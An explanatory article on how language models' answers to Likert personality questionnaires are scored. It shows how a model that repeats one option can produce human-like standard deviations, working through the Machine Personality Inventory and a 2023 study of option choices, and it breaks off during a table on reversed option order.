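# Comparing answer distributions, not only averages, when language models take Likert questionnaires

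## How a Likert questionnaire is given to a model and scored

A Likert questionnaire is a list of statements that a respondent rates on an ordered scale, usually with five or seven steps from full disagreement to full agreement. Psychologists use these questionnaires to measure people's personality and attitudes, and since about 2022 researchers have also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These researchers mostly report each trait's average score and standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average. Two respondents can match on both measures and still have answered quite differently. For example, one might answer eight questions with four 2s and four 4s, and the other with one 1, six 3s and one 5. Both sets of answers have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, even though they have no number in common.

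### Items, keys and reverse scoring

Many personality questionnaires given to language models draw on the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of over 3,000 short statements, called items, such as "Love to help others". Anyone may copy, edit or translate the items without asking or paying. The respondent chooses one of five options to say how well each item fits: "Very Accurate", "Moderately Accurate", "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", "Moderately Inaccurate" or "Very Inaccurate". A group of items measures one trait, usually one of the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

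Agreement does not always count in a trait's favour. Someone who agrees with "Love to help others" shows agreeableness, so that item is positively keyed. Someone who agrees with "Have difficulty imagining things" shows a lack of openness, so that item is negatively keyed. IPIP's scoring rules run the numbers in opposite directions for the two:

| Option chosen | "Love to help others" (positive, agreeableness) | "Have difficulty imagining things" (negative, openness) |
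|---|---|---|
| Very Accurate | 5 | 1 |
| Moderately Accurate | 4 | 2 |
| Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate | 3 | 3 |
| Moderately Inaccurate | 2 | 4 |
| Very Inaccurate | 1 | 5 |

The researcher numbers each answer from 1 for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate", then reverse-scores the negatively keyed items by replacing x with 6 − x. A higher number then always means more of the trait, so all the items for a trait can be averaged together. The raw answer distribution is the share of answers on each option before the reversal, and the scored distribution is the share at each number after it. If a respondent ticks "Very Accurate" for both items in the table, the raw distribution is entirely on one option, while the scored distribution is split evenly between 1 and 5.

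Reverse-scoring is easy to get wrong. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models used as survey respondents, corrects an earlier audit that had reversed the human answers to 13 negatively keyed items but not the model answers. On those items, a model with the same attitude as a person appeared to hold the opposite one, and the measured divergence roughly doubled. The mismatch, together with a flaw in the index of agreement bias, also inflated one model's apparent shift towards agreeing from 0.21 to 1.29 standard deviations.

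IPIP's formatting advice is to mix items from different scales and alternate positively and negatively keyed items, which encourages people to read each item. If all the items of a scale sit together and point the same way, people may notice that they measure one thing and give the same response to every item. Psychologists also worry about acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever it says. On a scale with only positively keyed items, someone who habitually agrees can't be distinguished from someone who has a lot of the trait. If half the items are negatively keyed, the agreements cancel out in the average.

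Johnson (2014) chose not to balance positively and negatively keyed items within the scales of the IPIP-NEO-120, a 120-item questionnaire presented in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*. He had seen little convincing evidence that response biases matter much in personality measurement, and he cited work by Schriesheim and Hill in which negatively keyed items made people's answers less accurate. The questionnaire has 65 positively and 55 negatively keyed items, spread unevenly across five traits. Of the 24 items for each trait, 18 are positively keyed for extraversion, 17 for neuroticism, 12 for openness, 11 for conscientiousness and 7 for agreeableness.

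The evidence from language models points against Johnson's view, which may well be right about people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) computes trait scores for 56 models twice, once from the positively keyed items alone and once from the negatively keyed items alone. A respondent who answers by content should get about the same score both times. The study concludes that response bias, rather than any underlying trait, determines how consistent the models' answers appear. Difficulty with words like "not" does not explain this, since dropping the negatively keyed items that contain a negation barely changed the correlation between the two sets of scores.

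*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reports a simpler test of the same kind, in which the experimenters asked 16 models whether an action was wise, and then whether it was unwise or a mistake. The paper traces the idea of asking a question in both directions to the psychologist Lee Cronbach in 1946. Seven models kept the same stance under all three reversed wordings. Four reversed their stance under all three, which means their apparent caution came from a tendency to choose one answer word.

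### The Machine Personality Inventory

The best-known attempt to apply this method to models is the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI). In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) assembled it from IPIP items and a short Big Five questionnaire. It has a 120-item version and a version of about 1,000 items, and every item is labeled with its trait and its key. The paper gives both statements in the table above as examples, but only "Love to help others" is on Johnson's list of 120.

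Each item goes into a separate copy of the prompt template. The prompt contains a statement describing the model ("You love to help others"), a question about how accurate the statement is, and five options lettered A to E, starting with "Very Accurate". It ends with the word "Answer:". One reason to mix positively and negatively keyed items for human respondents is to make it harder for them to notice that the whole list measures one thing. That reason doesn't apply to a model given one item at a time, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, is still a concern.

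The wording also varied between models, because Jiang and colleagues wrote the templates by hand to get usable answers. GPT-3.5 received the prompt just described. The prompt for BART, an older and smaller model, ended with "I think the best description of myself is option", and the one for T0++ numbered the options, with "Very Inaccurate" first. IPIP's guidance that the presentation format hardly matters is based on findings about people. With models, different prompts could explain part of any difference between two rows of the results.

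Many chat models declined to answer questions about their own opinions or experiences. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, lists the ways researchers worked around this: they told the model to reply with only a number, rewrote the items in the third person, or gave the model a role to play.

Once the answers are in, the score for a trait d is a plain average:

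Score_d = (1 / N_d) × Σ f(answer to item i)

Here the sum runs over the N_d items for the trait, and f is the conversion in the table, including reversal. The result lies between 1 and 5. Jiang and colleagues then take the standard deviation, σ, of the same N_d scores. They reason that a model with a stable personality should lean the same way on every item of a trait, which keeps σ low. They treat a σ close to the average person's as evidence that a personality exists. By that standard, they conclude that GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Alpaca, had reached human level.

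Given the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, including the answer letters A to E. Greedy decoding always records the most probable option, while sampling draws an option at random according to the probabilities. If a model puts 40% on A and 35% on B, it will answer A in all of 100 greedy runs but in only about 40 of 100 sampled runs.

Jiang and colleagues report setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding). In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) nevertheless criticise the MPI for using sampled answers that change each time the questionnaire is given. They may have been working from an earlier version of Jiang and colleagues' paper. In their own study, they recorded the most probable answer.

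### The human reference

A σ of 1.06 can't be interpreted without a human σ to compare it with, so Jiang and colleagues used Johnson's data. Over the years, Johnson had run the IPIP-NEO-120 on a website that gave visitors feedback on their personality for filling it in. The respondents were volunteers with an average age of about 25, and three in five were women. Of 690,863 completed questionnaires, Johnson kept 619,150 after removing duplicates and those with too many missing answers, too little internal consistency or signs of inattention.

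Johnson took the screening criteria from his earlier study, *Ascertaining the validity of individual protocols from Web-based personality inventories* (2005). There he estimated that about 3.5% of non-duplicate web questionnaires came from people who had apparently selected one option over and over without reading the items, compared with 0.9% of paper questionnaires. The screening matters for the comparison with models because it is meant to keep such people out of the human sample, and the MPI has no equivalent filter for models.

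Survey researchers have several routine checks of this sort. *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* describes long-string analysis, which finds each respondent's longest run of identical answers. IPIP's page on validity indices suggests counting how often each person used each option and considering whether to drop those who overused one, although it warns that the whole subject is controversial. Clinical questionnaires have built-in checks, which can also work on models. In *MindShift* (2025), researchers gave models the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. One of the inventory's validity scales flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered affirmatively 96% of the time, and the researchers excluded it.

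To get the reference values, Jiang and colleagues computed a mean and a σ for each of the 619,150 people separately, trait by trait, and then averaged over people:

| Trait | Average of personal means | Average of personal σ |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.44 | 1.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.60 | 0.99 |
| Extraversion | 3.41 | 1.03 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 | 1.02 |
| Neuroticism | 2.80 | 1.03 |

An average is a reasonable way to describe a typical respondent, but it omits how much people differ from one another and which options they chose. Both can be recovered from the item-by-item answers, which are public in the data archive that Kajonius and Johnson posted in 2019.

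The people and the models may not have answered the same question. Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, analysed answers from 320,128 Americans to the same questionnaire and describe its scale as running from "almost never" to "almost always". The MPI's options instead rate accuracy. If that description is right, the people and the models were given different option labels. This probably matters little for the averages, but it makes it harder to compare the options one by one.

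### Three standard deviations

Papers on this subject use "standard deviation" for at least three quantities. The answers can be pictured as a spreadsheet with one row for each respondent and one column for each item.

The standard deviation along a row measures how much one respondent's scores differ across the items of a trait. This is the MPI's σ, and it can be computed from a single pass through the questionnaire. The human values in the table above are averages of this quantity, so Jiang and colleagues compare the same measure for humans and models. Because σ is calculated from scored answers, a low value does not mean that the respondent kept choosing the same option. When Jiang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to be agreeable, it scored 5.00 on agreeableness with a σ of 0.00, which requires choosing "Very Accurate" on every positively keyed item and "Very Inaccurate" on every negatively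 keyed one.

Reading down a column gives the spread between respondents, on one item or on a trait score. Survey researchers usually care most about this spread because it measures how much people differ. A model that answers once fills only one row, so the spread exists only when researchers have a model play many people. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares simulated and human respondents on questions about using PCs and mobile devices, and finds that the variances (squared standard deviations) of the simulated answers were only 41% to 51% of the human ones. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of whether a scale's items vary together, still stayed near 0.94, because it depends on the ratio between the items' variances and the variance of the total score, and both had shrunk by similar proportions. Psychometricians call what alpha measures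 "internal consistency", but Jiang and colleagues use the same term for a low σ within one respondent.

Answers can also vary between repeated runs, when one model answers the same item many times under identical conditions. Greedy decoding should reduce this spread to zero or nearly zero. With sampling, the spread depends on the model's option probabilities and the temperature, and Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which personality scores changed with the temperature. A small spread shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it does not measure how much people's answers vary, because fifty runs of one model with one prompt are closer to one respondent asked fifty times than to fifty respondents.

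Published tables do not always make clear which of these kinds of spread they report. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gives standard deviations for five models on a questionnaire about how students learn. For the first group of items listed, GPT's is 0.56 and Gemini's is 1.59. The table's title describes the figures as "across items", and the paper interprets GPT's low values as a sign of stable answers across the items in each group, so the measure seems to match the MPI's σ. But an appendix also gives a standard deviation for each item, which requires many answers to the same item. At least some of the spread in the table may therefore be between simulated respondents, and 0.56 is not safely comparable with the human 1.06 until we know how much.

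## How one repeated answer produces a human-like mean and standard deviation

On an extraversion scale with seven positively keyed items and three negatively keyed ones, someone who answers "Moderately Accurate" to every item without reading it gets a 4 on each before reverse scoring. Reverse scoring turns the three negatively keyed answers into 2s, so the ten scores add up to 34 and their mean is 3.4. The 4s are 0.6 above the mean and the 2s are 1.4 below it, which gives a variance of (7 × 0.36 + 3 × 1.96) / 10 = 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.92.

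The average person in Jiang and colleagues' human data has an extraversion score of 3.41 and a standard deviation of 1.03. Anyone who saw only the two pairs of numbers would probably think the first came from an ordinary, slightly extraverted person.

Suppose a second respondent reads the items and really is mildly extraverted. This person answers "Moderately Accurate" to the seven positive items and "Moderately Inaccurate" to the three negative ones. A third respondent answers "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" to every item.

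| Respondent | Raw answers | Scored answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Moderately Accurate" | ten 4s | seven 4s, three 2s | 3.4 | 0.92 |
| Mild extravert | seven 4s, three 2s | ten 4s | 4.0 | 0 |
| Always neutral | ten 3s | ten 3s | 3.0 | 0 |

After reverse scoring, the mild extravert, who used two options, has no spread, while the person who ticked one option ten times has about as much spread as a typical human. A consistent trait gives a low standard deviation because the respondent agrees with items keyed in one direction and disagrees with items keyed in the other, and reverse scoring puts these answers on the same side. Reverse scoring doesn't change the neutral answer, since 6 − 3 = 3, so a respondent who always chooses it has a mean of exactly 3 and a standard deviation of 0 on any scale.

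### The formula for a constant responder

The same arithmetic works for any scale and any repeated answer. Let p be the share of items that are positively keyed and v the number of the repeated answer, from 1 for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate". The respondent scores v on the positive items and 6 − v on the negative ones, so

mean = pv + (1 − p)(6 − v)

standard deviation = |2v − 6| × √(p(1 − p))

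The second formula follows from there being only two scores. Call the gap between them g. The mean lies a distance (1 − p)g from the score on the positive items and pg from the score on the negative ones, so the variance is p(1 − p)²g² + (1 − p)p²g², which simplifies to p(1 − p)g². The gap between v and 6 − v is |2v − 6|. In the ten-item example the gap is 2 and √(0.7 × 0.3) is 0.458, which gives 0.92 again. (These formulas divide by the number of items. Software that divides by one less would give 0.97 for ten items, but the difference disappears on long scales.)

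On a balanced scale, with p = 0.5, the five possible constant responders look like this:

| Repeated answer | Score on positive items | Score on negative items | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Accurate | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Moderately Accurate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Moderately Inaccurate | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Very Inaccurate | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

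All five repeated answers give the same mean. The standard deviation depends only on how far the repeated answer is from the middle of the scale. Always picking an end option gives a standard deviation of 2, the largest possible on a 1-to-5 scale, so such a respondent stands out. Always picking an answer one step from the middle gives a standard deviation of 1, which is close to the human averages of 0.99 to 1.06 for the five traits.

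This also happens on unbalanced scales. The factor √(p(1 − p)) is 0.5 when half the items are positive and falls only to 0.4 when the split is 80 to 20. Someone who always answers "Moderately Accurate" therefore has a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1 on any scale with 20% to 80% positive items. The mean varies more over the same range, from 2.4 to 3.6. Always answering "Moderately Inaccurate" gives the same standard deviation but puts the mean on the other side of 3, at 2.6 in the ten-item example.

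### Answers that vary but ignore the statement

A respondent can ignore the statements without giving the same answer every time. A person might click at random, and a model might mostly choose one option and occasionally choose an adjacent one. The formulas extend to such cases as long as the raw answers are unrelated to the scoring key.

Let m be the mean of the raw answers and s² their variance. Reverse scoring flips an answer around the middle of the scale: one step above 3 becomes one step below. A share p of the answers keep their side and a share 1 − p change sides, so the average distance from 3 shrinks by the factor p − (1 − p):

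scored mean = 3 + (2p − 1)(m − 3)

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* uses a more general model of responding, which reduces to this formula when the respondent has no trait.

Flipping an answer around 3 doesn't change how far it is from 3. The average squared distance from 3 is therefore the same before and after reverse scoring, namely s² + (m − 3)². Subtracting the squared distance between the scored mean and 3 leaves

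scored variance = s² + 4p(1 − p)(m − 3)²

Setting s² = 0 gives the constant responder again. The second term is the spread that reverse-scoring adds when answers lean toward one side of the response scale. It is largest when half the items are reverse-scored and zero when all items are keyed in the same direction.

A respondent who picks among the five options with equal probability has m = 3 and s² = 2, which gives a scored mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. A second respondent could also pick at random but choose each option as often as people do. Based on the shares Song and colleagues report, these raw answers would have a mean of 3.06 and a standard deviation of 1.31. On a balanced scale, the scored mean would then be 3.00 and the standard deviation 1.31. Judged by standard deviation, the second respondent looks less human than one who answers "Moderately Accurate" every time,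 even though the second respondent's raw answers are distributed exactly like people's.

A respondent who ignores the statements can also match a human mean and standard deviation together. Johnson's questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO-120, has 24 extraversion items, 18 of them positive. Suppose the respondent answers at random, choosing "Very Accurate" 15% of the time, "Moderately Accurate" 57%, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" 23% and "Moderately Inaccurate" 5%. The raw mean is 3.82, and the formulas give a scored mean of 3.41 and a standard deviation of 1.03, which match the average person's figures to two decimals. On a single run of 24 items, chance would move the mean by about 0.2 either way. The formulas are exact for a constant responder, whose answers don't vary by chance.

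### The Machine Personality Inventory results

Jiang and colleagues knew that a mean alone proves little, because random answers also have a mean. They therefore based their case for personality on the standard deviation (σ), which they expected to be low in a consistent model and close to the human average.

These are the means for the 120-item version of the inventory, with σ in brackets, for four of the models and the human reference:

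| Trait | BART | T0++ | Alpaca | GPT-3.5 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.00 (2.00) | 4.00 (0.95) | 3.58 (1.08) | 3.50 (1.76) | 3.44 (1.06) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.83 (1.99) | 4.33 (0.47) | 3.75 (0.97) | 3.83 (1.52) | 3.60 (0.99) |
| Extraversion | 4.00 (1.73) | 3.83 (1.05) | 4.00 (1.00) | 4.00 (1.53) | 3.41 (1.03) |
| Agreeableness | 2.17 (1.82) | 4.39 (1.01) | 3.50 (0.87) | 3.58 (1.22) | 3.66 (1.02) |
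| Neuroticism | 3.83 (1.82) | 1.57 (0.73) | 2.75 (0.88) | 3.12 (1.69) | 2.80 (1.03) |

Alpaca's numbers fit the claim that it and GPT-3.5 had reached human-level consistency, since its σ is within 0.15 of the human value on every trait. GPT-3.5's numbers don't fit the claim, because its lowest σ, 1.22, is higher than the highest human one, and on the version with about 1,000 items its σ runs from 1.40 to 1.73. By the paper's own reasoning, a σ that high is a sign of instability. An earlier version of the paper tested GPT-3 instead and made the same kind of claim for it, with better support, because the reported figures work out to a σ between 0.57 and 1.14.

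T0++'s conscientiousness scores show what a consistent trait looks like. A mean of 4.33 and a σ of 0.47 over 24 items are only possible with sixteen 4s and eight 5s. To score 4 or 5 on every item, T0++ must have agreed with all eleven positive items and disagreed with all thirteen negative ones, which it could not have done by habitually favouring one option.

It is harder to say why T0++ answered that way. It scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, but a model that endorsed whatever sounded good would score that way too. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* points out that social desirability affects scores in the same way as a trait, because it also makes a respondent agree with items keyed in one direction and disagree with items keyed in the other. A low σ with a mean away from the middle of the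 scale is good evidence that a model responded to the statements, but it doesn't establish that the model has a personality.

### Testing the safeguard

In the appendix, Jiang and colleagues also consider a model that always answers "A". This option means "Very Accurate", which scores 5 on some items and 1 on others, so such a model would have a high variance and fail the consistency test.

The formulas make it possible to check this option by option. Johnson's key gives the number of positive items for each trait, and the rest is arithmetic. The table shows the mean and, in brackets, the standard deviation for a respondent who always answers "A", "B" ("Moderately Accurate") or "D" ("Moderately Inaccurate"):

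| Trait | Positive items out of 24 | Always "A" | Always "B" | Always "D" | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 12 | 3.00 (2.00) | 3.00 (1.00) | 3.00 (1.00) | 3.44 (1.06) |
| Conscientiousness | 11 | 2.83 (1.99) | 2.92 (1.00) | 3.08 (1.00) | 3.60 (0.99) |
| Extraversion | 18 | 4.00 (1.73) | 3.50 (0.87) | 2.50 (0.87) | 3.41 (1.03) |
| Agreeableness | 7 | 2.17 (1.82) | 2.58 (0.91) | 3.42 (0.91) | 3.66 (1.02) |
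| Neuroticism | 17 | 3.83 (1.82) | 3.42 (0.91) | 2.58 (0.91) | 2.80 (1.03) |

The "A" column matches BART's row in the results on all ten numbers to two decimals, so BART was almost certainly answering "Very Accurate" to everything. It could have produced the same numbers by choosing "Very Inaccurate" on equally many positive and negative items within each trait, but there is no reason to expect that coincidence in all five traits. BART's means on the longer version of the inventory also support this explanation. They are 3.38, 3.10, 3.28, 2.92 and 3.62, the same five means that Song and colleagues got from models that chose "Very Accurate" for all of the roughly 1,000 items.

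The safeguard works on BART. Its σ is far above the human value on every trait, so readers would not conclude that it has a stable personality.

The standard deviation does not reveal a model that always answers "B" or "D". A model that always answers "Moderately Accurate" ("B") has a σ between 0.87 and 1.00, never more than 0.16 from the human average. The largest gap for Alpaca, the model with the best claim to human-level consistency, is 0.15. Judged by σ alone, a model that gives the same answer to every statement is therefore about as close to the average person as Alpaca is. This happens in practice, since OPT-30B chose "Moderately Inaccurate" ("D") almost every time when Song and colleagues tested it.

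The earlier version of the paper gave "all B" as an example of a strategy that would inevitably produce high variance. Of the two examples, only "A" has that effect. In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues mention the separate problem of a model that always answers "C", the neutral option. Such a model is perfectly consistent, with a σ of 0, so it would pass a test for low σ but fail a test for matching the human σ.

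The formulas also show that the earlier version labelled variances as standard deviations. It gives BART a σ of 4.00 on openness, but scores from 1 to 5 can't have a standard deviation above 2. The later version gives the square roots. Song and colleagues seem to have taken their human figures from the earlier version, so their tables list human variances (such as 1.13 for openness) beside the models' standard deviations. This makes little difference because the human variances are close to 1, and so are their square roots. For the same reason, a constant "B" would have looked human in either version.

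### What the published figures leave open about Alpaca and GPT-3.5

Neither Alpaca nor GPT-3.5 was a constant responder. Half of the openness items are positively keyed, so any constant responder scores exactly 3.00 on that trait. Alpaca scored 3.58 and GPT-3.5 scored 3.50.

What the results can't settle is how often Alpaca fell back on a favourite option. Here are two ways to answer the 24 openness items:

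| Pattern | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3.58 | 1.08 |
| Second | 2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 |

In the first pattern, the respondent answers "B" to all twelve positive items and seven of the negative ones, then "D" to one negative item and "E" to the other four. In the second, the respondent gives two "A"s, seven "B"s and three "D"s to the positive items, and four "B"s, six "D"s and two "E"s to the negative ones. Both patterns score as four 5s, thirteen 4s and seven 2s, so both reproduce Alpaca's published openness figures. Yet the most common answer, "B", makes up 79% of the first pattern and 46% of the second. Alpaca may have followed either pattern or a different one, and we would need its raw answers to find out.

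The mean and σ together show how extreme the raw answers were, because reverse scoring doesn't change an answer's distance from 3. Adding σ² to the squared distance between the mean and 3 gives the average squared distance of the raw answers from 3. That squared distance is 4 for "Very Accurate" or "Very Inaccurate", 1 for a "Moderately" answer and 0 for a neutral one.

For GPT-3.5 on openness, the average squared distance from the scale's midpoint is 1.76² + 0.5², or about 3.35. To get an average that high, GPT-3.5 must have chosen one of the two "Very" options on at least 19 of the 24 items. This explains its large σ better than human-level consistency does. The calculation doesn't show how many of those answers were "Very Accurate" and how many were "Very Inaccurate", which we would need to know to detect a favourite option.

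### What a mean can rule out

The mean is more useful than σ in one situation. The raw mean of a respondent who ignores the statements is between 1 and 5, so the scored mean must lie between 3 − 2|2p − 1| and 3 + 2|2p − 1|. This range is very narrow on a nearly balanced scale.

On Agreeableness in the longer version of the inventory, the models that always answered "Very Accurate" scored 2.92. Such a model scores 5 on the positive items and 1 on the others, so if p is the share of positive items, 5p + (1 − p) = 2.92 and p is 0.48. The formula then gives only scores between 2.92 and 3.08, whichever options the respondent prefers, which excludes the human mean of 3.66. Random answers could fall slightly outside this range by chance, but with around 200 items per trait the typical error is only about 0.1.

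The method is weaker on scales with many more items scored in one direction than the other. On the 120-item version, a respondent who gives every statement the same answer must score exactly 3 on openness and between 2.83 and 3.17 on conscientiousness, and the human means for both scales are outside those limits. The same respondent can score from 2 to 4 on extraversion and from 2.17 to 3.83 on agreeableness and neuroticism, and the human means for all three are within those ranges.

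Matching both the mean and σ is harder than matching the mean alone. To reach the human agreeableness mean of 3.66 on the 120-item version, a respondent who ignored the statements would need a raw mean of about 1.42, which would push σ to at least 1.44, well above the human 1.02. Such a respondent could match both figures for extraversion or for neuroticism, but extraversion requires a raw mean of 3.82 and neuroticism one of 2.52, and a respondent with the same habit throughout the questionnaire can't have both. So if a model closely matched the average person on all ten figures, a fixed habit of ignoring the statements could not explain it.

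Matching the average person is a strange standard for a respondent, since real people differ from the average. So did T0++, whose answers plainly depended on what the items said. Its five means are 0.73 away from the human ones on average, while the average gap for a respondent who always answers "Moderately Inaccurate" is 0.47. Ranking the two by closeness to human means would therefore favor the constant respondent, even though it ignores every statement.

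A mean well outside the range that one repeated answer can produce shows that the answers depended on the items. A mean inside that range doesn't show whether they did, because someone with a middling amount of the trait will also score near 3 on a balanced scale.

Small gaps between means also need care. On the longer version, a constant "Very Accurate" gives an openness score of 3.38, the highest that repeating one answer can produce. The human mean of 3.44 is outside that range, but by only 0.06. Most readers would call that a match, especially as the human figure comes from the 120-item questionnaire, which uses a different set of items. Here σ, at 1.97, distinguishes the model from humans.

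As the key becomes more balanced and p approaches 0.5, the range of means that a respondent can produce while ignoring the statements shrinks towards 3, but the standard deviation of a constant "Moderately Accurate" rises to 1.00, almost exactly the human value. A questionnaire designer therefore can't fix the problems with both the mean and the standard deviation by changing the proportions of positive and negative items.

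Some newer models are still constant responders. Five of the 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* gave the same numerical answer to every item of a 300-item personality questionnaire. Four of them were small, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), but the fifth, TildeOpen-30b, has 30 billion.

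According to Johnson, between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait in that questionnaire are positively keyed. A model that answered 4 to all 300 items would have a mean between 2.8 and 3.2 and a standard deviation between 0.98 and 1.00 on every trait. The means might look a little flat, but the standard deviations would look human. Counting how often the respondent used each option, as IPIP suggests doing for people, would reveal the repeated answer, because all 300 responses would be the same.

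## The 2023 experiment that looked at the options models chose

In May 2023, Song and colleagues gave the Machine Personality Inventory to several language models and counted how often each model chose each option. OPT-30B answered "Moderately Inaccurate" to 93% of the statements, yet its standard deviations were close to the average person's. This paper is the source of the warning that a model can get plausible questionnaire scores by repeating one answer.

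### How the models took the questionnaire

Song and colleagues used the long version of the inventory, which has 989 items. Their main results cover five models: GPT2-XL from OpenAI, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-NeoX-20B from the research group EleutherAI, and OPT-13B and OPT-30B from Meta. These range from 1.5 billion parameters (GPT2-XL) to 30 billion (OPT-30B). An appendix adds ten more models from the same families. All 15 models had been trained only to predict the next word of a text, not to follow instructions.

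Models like these often fail to answer a question. When Song and colleagues let GPT-Neo-2.7B respond freely to "You worry about things", it wrote that the statement was correct and then that it was incorrect. So they calculated the probability the model gave each of the five options and recorded the most probable one.

Song and colleagues used two prompt formats. In the first, they lettered the options from (A) to (E) and recorded the most probable letter as the answer. With this format, a model may favour a letter regardless of the text beside it, and they cite evidence that even GPT-3 did this. In the second, they listed the options without letters and compared the probabilities of the option texts. Because longer texts contain more tokens and so tend to have lower total probabilities, they took the geometric mean of each text's token probabilities.

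For each format they wrote 36 versions of the prompt, tried them on 50 items, and kept the version with the highest mutual information for each model, which measures how strongly the option probabilities depend on the item. This favoured prompts under which the statement made a difference, so careless wording is unlikely to explain the results. All 36 versions could still have been poor prompts for these models.

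Finally, they changed the order of the options. They proposed that a valid questionnaire result should have option-order symmetry, meaning that the answer to an item stays the same when its options are reordered. They cite studies in which reversing the options did not change people's personality results.

### One option for most statements

These are the percentages of answers on each option, with letters and in the original order:

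| Respondent | Very Accurate | Moderately Accurate | Neither | Moderately Inaccurate | Very Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 73.91 | 21.54 | 4.55 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 16.89 | 3.64 | 0 | 79.47 | 0 |
| OPT-13B | 87.46 | 12.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 98.89 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |
| OPT-30B | 6.88 | 0 | 0 | 93.12 | 0 |
| People | 14.80 | 29.08 | 18.98 | 21.77 | 15.37 |

The human row pools many people's answers, so a typical individual probably uses the options less evenly than the row shows. Still, a person who gave the same answer to 93% or 99% of such varied statements would look careless.

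The problem can't be seen in OPT-30B's scores. The table below compares its means, with standard deviations in brackets, with those of a respondent who always answers "Moderately Inaccurate" and those of the average person. The human figures come from Jiang and colleagues' later version.

| Trait | OPT-30B | Always "Moderately Inaccurate" | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.83 (1.23) | 2.81 (0.98) | 3.44 (1.06) |
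| Conscientiousness | 3.14 (1.12) | 2.95 (1.00) | 3.60 (0.99) |
| Extraversion | 2.88 (1.00) | 2.86 (0.99) | 3.41 (1.03) |
| Agreeableness | 3.06 (1.05) | 3.04 (1.00) | 3.66 (1.02) |
| Neuroticism | 2.67 (0.99) | 2.69 (0.95) | 2.80 (1.03) |

All five standard deviations are within 0.17 of the human ones, as the formulas for a constant responder predict. Only the neuroticism mean is close to the human one, and the other four means are about half a point below the human ones.

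GPT-NeoX-20B's mean scores were close to the human means on only two traits, openness (3.38 against 3.44 for humans) and extraversion (3.23 against 3.41), though Song and colleagues cite it as a model with human-like means. Its means were further from the human ones on conscientiousness (3.06 against 3.60), agreeableness (2.89 against 3.66) and neuroticism (3.60 against 2.80), and its standard deviations were nearly double those of humans.

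GPT-Neo-2.7B is a better example than either. It chose "Moderately Inaccurate" for 79% of the items, yet its means for openness, extraversion and neuroticism were 3.29, 3.18 and 2.75, all within 0.23 of the human means. Its standard deviations on those traits ranged from 1.16 to 1.28. Someone who saw only these three traits would have little reason for suspicion. Its means for conscientiousness and agreeableness, though, were about 0.6 below the human means. None of the five models matched people on every trait, so the experiment supports only the claim that a model that mostly repeats one option can have human-like means on some traits, or human-like standard deviations.

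The paper also misprints two figures in the scored distribution for GPT-NeoX-20B. It lists the share of 2s as 1.01 and the share of 4s as 0.10 in a row of fractions, where no share can exceed 1. These two figures are evidently percentages, since they add up to the 1.11% of answers that were "Moderately Inaccurate" (eleven of 989, ten to positively keyed items and one to a negatively keyed item). The appendix gives the correct fractions, 0.01 and 0.00.

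OPT-30B's other answers, the 7% that were "Very Accurate", might have depended on the statements. The means and standard deviations imply that they made up roughly 18% of the answers on openness, 9% on conscientiousness and less than 4% on each of the other traits. On conscientiousness, about 85% of them went to positively keyed items, which are only about half of that scale. On openness, they were split almost evenly between positively and negatively keyed items. So the model's answers show slight sensitivity to content on conscientiousness, or perhaps just a tendency to agree with flattering statements.

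### Reversing the options

In the lettered format, the letters stayed in place, with (A) always first, and only the answer texts changed position. The appendix also gives results for other orders, including "Moderately Accurate", "Very Accurate", "Very Inaccurate", "Moderately Inaccurate", "Neither". The table shows each model's most common answer and the letter beside it.

| Model | Original order | Reversed order | "Moderately Accurate" first |
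|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Very Accurate, 74% (A) | Neither, 88% (C) | Moderately Accurate, 89% (A) |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Moderately Inaccurate, 79% (D) | Very Inaccurate, 84% (A) | Moderately Inaccurate, 67% (D) |
| OPT-13B | Very Accurate, 87% (A) | Very Inaccurate, 99% (A) | Moderately Accurate, over 99% (A) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Very Accurate, 99% (A) | Very Inaccurate, 100% (A) | Moderately Accurate, 100% (A) |
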